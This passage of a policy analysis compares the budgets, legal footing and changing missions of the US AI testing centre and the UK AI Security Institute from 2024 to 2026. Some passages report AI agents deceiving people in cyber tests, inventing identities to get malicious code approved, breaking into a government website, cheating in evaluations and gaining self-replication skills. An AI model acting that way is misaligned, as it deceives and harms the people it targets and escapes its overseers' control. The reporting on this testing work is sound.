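Congress gave the centre $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The number of models worth testing grew over that period, and if prices rose by 3 per cent a year, the third payment bought nearly 6 per cent less than the first.

The administration proposed cutting NIST's budget for 2026, but Congress increased it to $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement. ARI (2026) gives these figures in a letter asking House appropriators for more funding. The centre's share was about half of one per cent of NIST's budget. Cutting the centre would therefore save little, which may give it some protection, although Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment for a saving that was also mostly symbolic.

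The centre also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally pays for upgrades to government computer systems. The loan brings the centre's funding for 2026 to about $15 million. Agencies usually have to repay at least part of such a loan, and this one does not raise the amount Congress will start from when it sets the centre's later budgets.

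The loan also explains why press accounts of the centre's size disagree. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the centre's funding, while the Associated Press reports about eight times. Transformer puts the centre's funding at $15 million and the Associated Press at $10 million, but both put the British budget between $80 million and $90 million.

Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. On 8 November, the Associated Press still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, so the new fiscal year had brought no visible increase. Either a stopgap law carrying the old amount forward or a full-year appropriation of the same size could explain this.

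### The bill to make it permanent

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would establish the centre in law. The House science committee approved it unanimously in late June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice the current appropriation. Congress would still have to provide the money in later appropriations laws.

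Obernolte wanted $100 million, the figure in a much larger AI bill that he had drafted with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. That bill had stalled, mainly because of a dispute over how far it should override state laws. Accounts differ on what happened when he tried to add that amount to H.R. 9363. Two of Transformer's sources say a House rule stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them, because appropriators had set a $20 million ceiling. Roll Call and FedScoop report that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million at the committee's meeting and then withdrew it.

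The second account is more reliable on what happened at the meeting, since two outlets agree and Roll Call quotes him there. The ceiling could still be the reason he withdrew. Open opposition to the centre was not the obstacle. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but warned against anything that might "undermine future progress on the bill". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the increase. In July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also told the committee that the centre needed more resources, partly because testing experts can earn far more in private companies.

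The text matters more than the vote. The draft of the House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) dated 16 June, before the committee met, would do the following:

- The centre's director would have a right to take part in any White House process on AI policy that involves several agencies, and could send advice directly to the National Security Council.
- The director "may" publish evaluations but would not have to, and would need a company's consent to publish information it had supplied.
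- The centre would have no power to regulate, and no government could use information from a company's tests to regulate that company.
- The commerce secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules, at salaries up to the vice president's.
- The law would expire five years after it took effect.

Despite the word "permanent", the centre's statute would expire in late 2031 if the draft became law at the end of 2026. That is only a few months into the last fiscal year for which the statute authorises money. The centre's supporters would then have to win another vote, perhaps in a year when AI safety gets little political attention.

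The publication rules would also leave the main problem of 2026 in place. The centre can report on open-weight Chinese models without permission because anyone can download and test them. To test an unreleased American model, it depends on material from the developer, which could refuse to make that material public. The draft would require a yearly report to Congress on the centre's budget and priorities, but not on the results for particular models. It also does not restrict the removal of the director, so it would not have protected Burns.

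The last firm news of H.R. 9363 is from July, when it had left committee but still needed a vote of the full House. The bill would name the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The centre does not use that name, so the bill had almost certainly not become law by November. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

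They may have a better chance under the new Democratic majorities. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Divided government would also cut the centre's yearly risk of closure from 9 or 10 per cent to about 5 per cent, by the method used earlier with Lewis's data. But a hostile president can severely weaken an agency without Congress's help.

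### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a small group of senior officials who are to coordinate the government's work on AI and keep the United States ahead of other countries. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump had already ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which changed the centre's name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

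Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. None of them runs the Commerce Department or NIST. In MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*, a White House official listed six other parts of the government that Clayton worked with, but not the Commerce Department.

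The force therefore has no clear formal relationship with the centre. The Associated Press reported in November that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to "an office of the White House", but did not say which one. Its sources were two anonymous former officials who knew of continuing conversations about the arrangement. The headline says staff already report to the White House, but the article establishes only that officials asked them to. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, and pointed to the new force in its statement.

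Clayton may supervise the centre. He leads the force, and on 23 November a White House official confirmed that he would also serve as acting national cyber director after Cairncross's departure. He therefore leads the unnamed office if it is either the force or the cyber director's office.

The centre also has possible rivals. In July Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator for AI models, similar to the body that the American securities industry pays to police itself (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In September the leading developers promised Trump that they would work with independent auditors. If those arrangements grow, officials may ask why they still need a testing office at NIST.

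### The scorecard from 2024 to 2026

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Open | Open; renamed in June | Open; renamed again in the autumn |
| Legal basis | Department's decision | Unchanged | Unchanged; bill approved in committee |
| Money | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million of a loan |
| Staff | Mostly recent hires, with a director | Director left; most staff faced dismissal in February | Strong specialists, but departures and an acting head |
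| Mandate | Guidelines for safe AI; tests of new models | Demonstrable security risks, foreign models, contact with industry | Much the same, with more work on incidents |
| Independence | Under NIST and the commerce secretary | Same chain of command | White House removed a director; officials paused reports; informal White House reporting |
| Published output or influence | Joint tests with Britain; draft guidelines | Guidelines; tests of Chinese models | Chinese assessments and incident guidance; little say over American models |

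The first three rows of the table hardly changed. The damage was to staff, independence and output, mostly in 2026. This is partial hollowing out, and the 2025 renaming may be a case of conversion.

The 2024 column is a low baseline because the centre was then a year old and had published very little. Its 40 or more evaluations suggest that it did far more testing in 2025 and early 2026 than in its first year, even though the public learned less about the results.

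### What closeness to the White House brings

Supporters of a closer link to the White House think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The Mythos episode supports them on prominence. The centre had the expertise and an official place in the Commerce Department, but people nearer the president made the decision. H.R. 9363 would give the director a place in White House discussions, where the centre's advice would be harder to ignore.

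The case on money is weaker. The executive branch found $10 million for the centre through the loan, and Kratsios has supported it in Congress. But Congress decides the annual appropriation, which had not visibly risen by November, and the members pushing for $100 million did not ask for the centre to move closer to the president.

Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress results that embarrass the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, says that treating model safety as a national security matter makes secrecy easier to justify and pushes aside risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights. The White House's handling of its testing framework gives some grounds for these concerns. The cyber director's office refused to release key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September, according to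 The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

However, keeping the centre inside the Commerce Department did not protect it. The White House removed Burns, and its officials helped to stop the reports, months before anyone described the new reporting arrangement. A closer link may therefore reduce the centre's independence less than the critics expect, because it had already lost much of it. But it adds the danger that officials could influence which models the centre tests, or how it words a finding, before there is a report to suppress. Congress or a journalist would find that much harder to detect than a missing publication.

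An informal link is the worst kind, because it gives the centre no right to be heard and can end whenever the official who wanted it leaves, as Cairncross did within weeks of the Associated Press report. The White House pandemic office was closer to the president than the centre has ever been, and it still lost its staff within a few months. The seat that H.R. 9363 would guarantee is better, but only if it comes with a duty to publish results, which the June draft left out.

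## The British institute

The UK institute has no more legal protection than the US centre, and two British governments could have dropped it without passing a law. Labour kept it after defeating the Conservatives in July 2024. Two years later a new Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department that housed the institute and moved the institute closer to his own office. By the end of 2026 it had more money, staff and influence than at its founding. But it still needed a developer's agreement to test an unreleased model, and in September the White House asked American developers to hold back their newest models.

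### From taskforce to Cabinet Office

The institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. Its original purpose was largely economic. Ministers wanted Britain to have its own expertise in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. According to UK Parliament's transcript of a House of Lords hearing, a questioner observed that the taskforce had shifted towards safety and risk once it was running. The minister, Viscount Camrose, replied that safety and innovation did not conflict, because people had to trust AI before they would adopt it.

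The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the investor Ian Hogarth chaired both. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, critics thought the institute might slow innovation or repeat work that companies already did. Labour, then in opposition, wanted the government to go further and set binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. In office, it kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

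Until July 2026 the institute was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Burnham then abolished DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) also announced an AI Taskforce and a prime ministerial adviser on AI. It gave economic growth and better public services as the reasons for the changes and did not mention AI's dangers.

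The move brought the institute closer to power, but it was disruptive. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports Hogarth's warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. The latest staff figures predate the move, so they can't show whether he was right.

### What the money covers

| Announcement | Amount | Years covered | Amount per year |
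|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million | Start-up money from 2023 | No fixed amount |
| Budget for 2025/26 | £66 million | April 2025 to March 2026 | £66 million |
| Spending Review, June 2025 | £240 million | April 2026 to March 2030 | £60 million |
| Budget, October 2026 | A further £120 million | Not stated | £30–40 million if spread up to March 2030 |

According to the plans that DSIT (2025) published, the institute's budget was £66 million in 2025/26 and £240 million in total for the next four years, or £60 million a year. The institute therefore faced a cut of 9 per cent in 2026/27, followed by a flat budget "to maintain current operations". If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about 16 per cent less than £66 million did in 2025/26. Press accounts tend to confuse the two sums. Mint, for instance, gives them side by side, as if the £66 million were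 a yearly share of the £240 million.

The government settled the £240 million in June 2025, during a lull in official attention, so even a small cut was a good result. The £120 million came after the incidents of 2026, when alarm had returned. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no spending period for this money, although it spreads another institute's £23 million over three years. If all £120 million arrives by March 2030, the institute will have £360 million for the four years, two-thirds of it agreed during the lull.

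Two press estimates put the institute's budget at six and eight times the US centre's. Eight is the better guide to lasting support because the lower estimate includes the centre's temporary loan. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, the institute's £60 million budget is about $80 million, eight times the centre's annual appropriation. If the new money raises the institute's budget to £100 million a year, the ratio will be about thirteen.

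### How it became useful

The institute mainly tests models before their release, and at first it struggled to get access to them. In 2024 a committee of MPs was concerned by reports that some developers had not given the institute the early access they had promised at Bletchley Park, according to Computer Weekly. By March 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, signed access agreements with the major developers and hired over 100 technical staff. These claims come from DSIT (2026), which was describing its own work, but the developers' documents partly support them. OpenAI and Anthropic have used their system cards, the reports they publish with new models, to disclose vulnerabilities that the institute found. Other testers also use Inspect, the institute's open-source software for running evaluations.

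In August 2026 the institute disclosed that, during its cyber tests, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken deceptive actions that nobody had asked for. The Indian Express reported that one agent invented online identities to persuade a human to approve malicious code for a live website. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that finding such behaviour was "exactly what AISI was set up to do". The discovery was valuable, but the institute's own agents had targeted real people and organisations, and a less friendly minister could have used that as a reason to give the work to a security agency.

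In practice the institute works more closely with the security agencies but has kept its work. In October Narayan announced that it would work with the digital department and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, to develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

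The institute also has the attention of prime ministers. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, became Keir Starmer's AI adviser in 2025 while keeping her job at the institute. In November 2026 the institute wrote to Burnham that AI's abilities could outpace people's control of them, although this remained highly uncertain. He quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he had also asked the institute to publish the letter and was creating a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

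The letter is a good example of an institution renewing the attention it depends on. AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office in July, according to the Financial Times. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* also quotes a commentator who thought it took the letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions to get him "truly exercised". Both came within the same few days, so no one can say how much of his concern was due to the letter. The letter came a month after the Budget, so it can't explain the extra £120 million.

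### Voluntary access and no statute

The institute has no statutory footing. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* confirmed in September 2026 that the institute has no statutory power and developers work with it voluntarily. It can't demand a model, delay a release or fine a company.

Labour had promised to change this, at least in part. In its reply to an earlier committee report, the government said it would put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites press reports that the planned bill would turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund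 but do not run from day to day. The bill was also to make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding.

No such bill had appeared by late 2026. When Narayan promised new safeguards in October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

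In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee then asked for a law in the next parliamentary session to create a regulator separate from the institute. The regulator could pause dangerous training and block releases. According to Society for Computers &amp; Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the institute would supply technical evidence. This could suit the institute, because the regulator would need its results and developers may be more open with a tester that can't punish them. But the regulator would have the firmer legal basis, and if it hired its own testers, ministers might eventually question why they were funding both.

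Until Parliament passes something, a hostile minister would have plenty of options:

- The government could close the institute or merge it with another body by an internal decision. Burnham's reorganisation showed how quickly a prime minister can remove a whole department.
- It could redirect the money. Parliament approves spending at the level of departments, not a protected sum for the institute. DSIT called its four-year figures a guide and kept the right to "deprioritise" work that disappointed it. In a memorandum on 2026/27, DSIT added that allocations could change within the year. The Cabinet Office probably has similar freedom.
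- Ministers could narrow the list of risks to test for or keep results private. Burnham asked for the November letter to be public, but another prime minister could have left it in a drawer.

Dismissing individual experts would be harder, because civil service rules prevent ministers from making most appointments and dismissals themselves. A British minister would have struggled to remove a career official as quickly as the White House removed Collin Burns. MPs could also question ministers about a closure, though they could not veto it.

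The institute's worst interruption so far came from the American government. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving the institute early access. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that it had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and that nobody outside the United States had received Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

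The White House relented in October after Narayan lobbied it, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. By 12 October the institute was testing the newest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British law requiring tests before a company sells a model in Britain might not have prevented the interruption, because a company under pressure from Washington could have released the model elsewhere first.

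### The new bodies of October 2026

The Treasury set out its AI plans for the Budget of 28 October two days after the PHP shutdowns. Officials can hardly have designed the package that quickly. Likelier causes are the hacks by OpenAI and Anthropic models over the summer and an OpenAI model's break-in at an Australian government health website, which emerged in September, according to The Straits Times. Besides the institute's £120 million, the government announced several new bodies and programmes.

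| Body or programme | Money | Task |
|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Use AI to detect and track biological threats |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, part of the NCSC | £70 million | Find cyber weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60 million | Develop cyber defences that use AI agents |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents |
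| AI Cyber Security Centre of Excellence, Manchester | No separate figure | Train government specialists |

The amount for the agentic unit comes from Professional Security (2026), and the others from HM Treasury. The four sums add up to £270 million, more than twice what the institute received. The trade association techUK had asked for more money for the institute, and in *Budget Bytes* (2026) it welcomed the increase.

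This looks like 2023 again, with a new period of political attention and a new set of bodies. The large difference is that in 2023 the government was preparing for models that might misbehave, whereas the agentic unit will investigate things that models have already done. Its work should continue as long as the incidents do, so it may come to resemble the National Transportation Safety Board more than the institute does.

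The unit that the Budget funded to respond to rogue agents also overlaps with the institute. Only 16 days before the Budget, Narayan had asked the institute, the NCSC and the digital department to work out how to contain such agents. The biosecurity lab's boundaries are equally unclear. Eastern Eye reported in *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* that details of the lab's remit had yet to emerge, and the institute already tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. The new bodies will want many of the same specialists, and a later government looking for savings could easily merge them.

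Another weakness is the lab's dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products may add to the threats it studies. The two companies are to provide it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice its public funding. The credits give the lab access to the best tools and probably cost the companies much less than their face value.

### Why Britain differed from the United States

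| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Open | Open; renamed in February | Open; moved to the Cabinet Office in July |
| Legal basis | Ministerial decision | Unchanged | Unchanged; no bill |
| Money | Start-up funding | £66 million for 2025/26; four more years agreed | £60 million for 2026/27; a further £120 million with no stated years |
| Staff | Just over 30 technical staff in May | Growing | Over 100 technical staff by March |
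| Mandate | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | More emphasis on security | New work on agent incidents and international standards |
| Independence | Inside DSIT; voluntary access | Same | Inside the Cabinet Office; White House interrupted access |
| Published output or influence | Early evaluations; joint tests with the US centre | First *Frontier AI Trends Report* | Findings in system cards; disclosure of deceptive agents; letter to the prime minister |

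The institute did better than the US centre on money, staff and output, but no better on its legal basis. Agreement between the parties is the simplest explanation. Lewis found that a change of governing party usually endangers agencies in the United States, but Labour came to power wanting stricter AI policy than the Conservatives had. De Zoete had been Sunak's adviser on AI, and a Labour government was content to have him run the institute. Agreement between the parties explains why nobody tried to close the institute in 2024. It explains the money less well, because the US centre also had supporters in both parties and its appropriation never rose. Britain has also not yet had a government that disliked the institute.

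Early money explains more of the difference. With £100 million at the start, the taskforce could hire specialists and buy computing power before the lull, so by 2025 it had results that developers and ministers wanted to keep. The US centre started with $10 million and was still mostly new hires when the dismissals were threatened. Britain's budgeting also helped, because a Spending Review gave the institute four years of planned money at once, while the centre had to wait for Congress every year. However, the early money resulted from Sunak's enthusiasm, so part of its apparent effect may come from having a prime minister as founder.

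The institute moved to the Cabinet Office only in July 2026, after the lull, so the Cabinet Office can't have protected it then. Its earlier place in DSIT may have helped, since it was a prominent part of a small new department, whereas the US centre was a tiny part of NIST. But the institute survived when DSIT disappeared. Being in the Cabinet Office has so far increased its influence, because Burnham listens to it, but his successor may not.

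## What the changes of name and mission meant

Between February 2025 and October 2026, the UK institute, the US centre and the international network that links them lost the word "safety" from their names. Critics saw a retreat from the subject, but a government may also rename an unfashionable office so that new political leaders will leave it alone. We can't tell from the names alone which happened. It is more useful to compare the tasks officials gave each body before and after the change, and then look at what its staff published.

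### What officials dropped, kept and added

In British usage in 2023, AI safety covered accidents, misuse and harm to society. Security usually means protection against somebody who intends harm, such as a hacker or a hostile state. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) included both in the institute's remit. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It was to test for capabilities that could help an attacker, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer restrain a system. The effects on society included bias, discrimination, manipulation and damage to democracy.

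The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". It would gain a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Freedom of speech had never been one of the four areas. At the same conference that day, Vice President Vance accused European governments of retreating from free speech, so Kyle may have chosen the phrase partly for Washington.

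Loss of control remained part of the mission. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle called losing control of advanced AI "catastrophic", although this could happen without an attacker. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said his own department would handle bias through a research competition and its work on AI assurance. Burnham abolished that department in July 2026, which makes it harder to tell who is responsible for bias now.

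The American institute's mission changed more. When the Commerce Department announced the institute in November 2023, it wanted standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and a place for researchers to study emerging risks and known harms. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* replaced these goals with six tasks in June 2025. The tasks still included voluntary guidelines and testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but left out content authentication and known harms. Additions included tracking international competition in AI and ensuring American "dominance" of international standards.

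Lutnick also promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the office's guidelines were voluntary. Carvao (2025) found his language somewhat contradictory, because he offered in the same statement to hold AI systems to national security standards.

By March 2026 the centre's priorities had moved further from the founding ones. In a presentation, NIST (2026) listed five: spreading AI through the American economy, making other countries receptive to American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. None of the five is about finding dangerous abilities in American models, though secure deployment could include it.

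The second American renaming formally changed almost nothing beyond the name. President Trump signed the order behind it, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September. It applies the new term to agencies' public documents but does not require them to alter existing regulations or contracts, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that had covered artificial intelligence for years, had the new heading by the next day. In November the centre's six tasks on the NIST website were the same as in June 2025, except that "SI" had replaced "AI" and they no longer mentioned one NIST laboratory.

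The order also defines the new term by the existing legal definition of AI, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* points out. But the order asks the science adviser to send the president draft legislation with a new definition, and to assess whether it should replace the old one. If Congress passed such a law, the new label could still change what some other laws cover.

A more important change that October concerned the centre's staff. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report by The Information that the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser and the national cyber director. This left the list of tasks unchanged, so a comparison of mission texts would not show it.

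In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members confirmed the decision at a meeting in San Diego, and the British government published it on 9 December in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The ten members stayed the same, and Britain became coordinator.

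| Change | Dropped | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, February 2025 | Bias and discrimination | Cyber, chemical and biological risks; safeguards; loss of control | Criminal misuse; closer work with defence |
| US centre, June 2025 | Content authentication; known harms | Voluntary testing and guidelines; cyber, chemical and biological risks | Foreign models; competition; resistance to foreign regulation |
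| US centre, autumn 2026 | Nothing | All six tasks | The term "super intelligence" |
| Network, December 2025 | Safety as the stated subject | Members; shared work on testing | A British coordinator |

### What the British institute published afterwards

Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", but a minister can promise to keep a subject and still let it decline. The AI Security Institute's blog, *Updates on AISI's work*, allows a rough check. It lists 97 posts between February 2024 and October 2026. The counts below are based on each post's title and summary.

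| Period | All posts | Mainly on loss of control, alignment or oversight | Mainly on safeguards against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to the renaming | 25 | 1 (4%) | 1 |
| Rest of 2025 | 31 | 8 (26%) | 3 |
| January to October 2026 | 41 | 10 (24%) | 2 |

The share of posts about alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend), loss of control and human oversight rose from one in 25 to about one in four in 2025. Few ministers were talking about such risks that year, so renewed alarm can't explain the increase. Safeguards remained a small but regular subject.

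Blog posts are a crude measure. Counting another three borderline early posts, on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and on automating AI research, would raise the early share to 16 per cent. The institute had also grown, and some of the work published soon after the renaming must have begun before it. RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model could copy itself across the internet, came out only a couple of months later. None of this suggests that research on loss of control declined.

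The institute also paid other people to do such work. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* describes the Alignment Project, a research fund whose backers include the Canadian institute and Amazon Web Services. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that in the institute's own tests, models' success at the steps needed for self-replication rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, though the institute had no evidence of a model trying this spontaneously.

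Research on AI's effects on society continued too. In May 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* still included manipulation and the effects of widespread AI use, alongside cyber misuse, dangerous science, crime and autonomous systems. Later posts covered political persuasion, chatbots that misinform voters, and flattery by chatbots. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* was therefore wrong to describe the change as a pivot to cybersecurity.

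Research on bias, which the government had promised in 2023, disappeared from the institute's plans, but the institute had not yet done much of it. Bias had hardly appeared in its public work, and none of the 25 posts before the renaming was mainly about bias or discrimination.

### What the American centre published

The US centre has no comparable series of posts, and the halt to its reports on American models makes its work harder to judge. Its output in 2026 included assessments of Chinese models, a post about AI agents that cheat in evaluations, and a review, listed by NIST, of how organisations monitor AI systems after release. The assessments fit the new interest in competition, but the post and the review would have suited the old institute just as well. Transformer reports that the centre still had a head of AI safety in mid-2026, Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at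 OpenAI.

The centre's six listed tasks do not include loss of control. Its instructions are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" to national security, which in June 2025 might have ruled out worries about agents escaping their developers' control. After the summer of 2026 nobody could call that risk hypothetical. In October the centre and its partners published their practices for handling agents that break the rules during training or testing. Officials had not altered the mandate, but it now covered more because events had made the risk demonstrable.

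The centre's advisory body changed as well. NIST had founded a consortium of companies, universities and other groups to help with AI safety standards, and the consortium grew to about 280 members. In May 2026 it became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, with a remit to encourage innovation, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. NIST had published so little about the consortium's earlier meetings and results that outsiders cannot tell what the change displaced.

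One of the consortium's six new groups works on bias, the subject Britain had dropped. The group aims to make language models more useful for intelligence analysis, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. Another group covers chemical and biological security.

### Too narrow, too military or properly focused

Kyle defended the British change by arguing that the institute employed scientists, who should not decide "what counts as bias or discrimination". Judging whether a model can help somebody make a nerve agent is mostly a technical matter, but judging whether its answers are fair is partly political, and an office that rules on fairness will make unnecessary enemies. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, added that it had focused on security from the start.

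A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* replied that the need to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment remained. Deciding what is "most serious" is also a political judgement, which weakens Kyle's argument. A biased system that wrongly denies thousands of people a benefit does serious harm without threatening national security.

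Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objected to the turn towards defence. Advanced models have security flaws, and adversaries may be able to extract sensitive data from them. Khlaaf feared that superficial checks made in the name of security would clear such models for military use before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships, such as the government's agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. The government announced that agreement together with the institute's new name, although a different government unit had negotiated it.

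The institute's published work does not look superficial. By the time it was renamed, it had broken the safeguards of every model it had tested, and in 2026 it disclosed serious misbehaviour by its own test agents. But Khlaaf's concern was about defence, and hardly any of the institute's defence work is public. Kyle told the Munich conference that the government would share results from models of all origins with its allies but could not discuss them publicly. Even so, the institute has since published comparisons of Chinese and American models' hacking abilities.

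The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, had the opposite complaint. Bhatti argued in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that the new name "achieves little" because the institute had always concentrated on extreme risks. She wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using AI. The blog supports her account of the institute's past. But her proposal would have given the institute a wholly different purpose, and a year and a half later ministers badly needed people who could test models for hacking ability.

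The renaming also changed who might defend the institute. Groups that care about discrimination or jobs now have less reason to support it, while the Home Office and the defence ministry have more. If ministers ever propose closing it, the departments' support will probably help more than the groups' would, but the departments may also want more of the work kept secret.

### The network and the other institutes

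The network remained active under its new name. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* records that members met in Seoul in July 2026 and agreed on guidance for automated testing of language models, from setting objectives to choosing tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published the guidance as *Best Practice* (2026).

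The new name is probably easier to accept for governments that disagree about the purpose of testing. British ministers present the network as a way to build trust in AI, whereas NIST writes of reflecting "American values" and countering "authoritarian influence". Both can support better measurement, but the network's members may agree on how to run a test without ever agreeing on which results should worry them.

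The other institutes receive much less press coverage than the British and American ones, and evidence about their work in 2026 is uneven.

| Body | Form and legal basis | Published money | Signs of work | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Government decision; inside a public IT agency | Unclear | Testing guides in 2024; network member | Active at first; too little evidence for 2026 |
| South Korea | Inside a state research institute; the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for it | Unclear | Network met in Seoul in July 2026 | Probably active |
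| Singapore | University centre that the government designated | S$50 million for the centre, granted before the designation | Carries the network's 2026 guidance on its website | Active |
| Canada | Government decision | C$50 million over five years | Helps to fund the Alignment Project | Active, at least as a funder |
| India | Group of universities and other partners under a national AI programme | Unclear | Outside the network | Too little evidence |
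| France | Steering group for existing state bodies; no separate legal identity | Unclear | Network member | Too little evidence |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision, with duties under the AI Act | Within the Commission's budget | Supervises the Act's rules for general-purpose models | Active |

None of these bodies clearly exists in name only. France's comes closest in form because it had no separate organisation when the government announced it in January 2025, but the agencies it coordinates have their own experts. India's absence from the network does not show that its institute is idle. Membership is weak evidence of activity, since sending an official to a meeting twice a year takes almost no resources.

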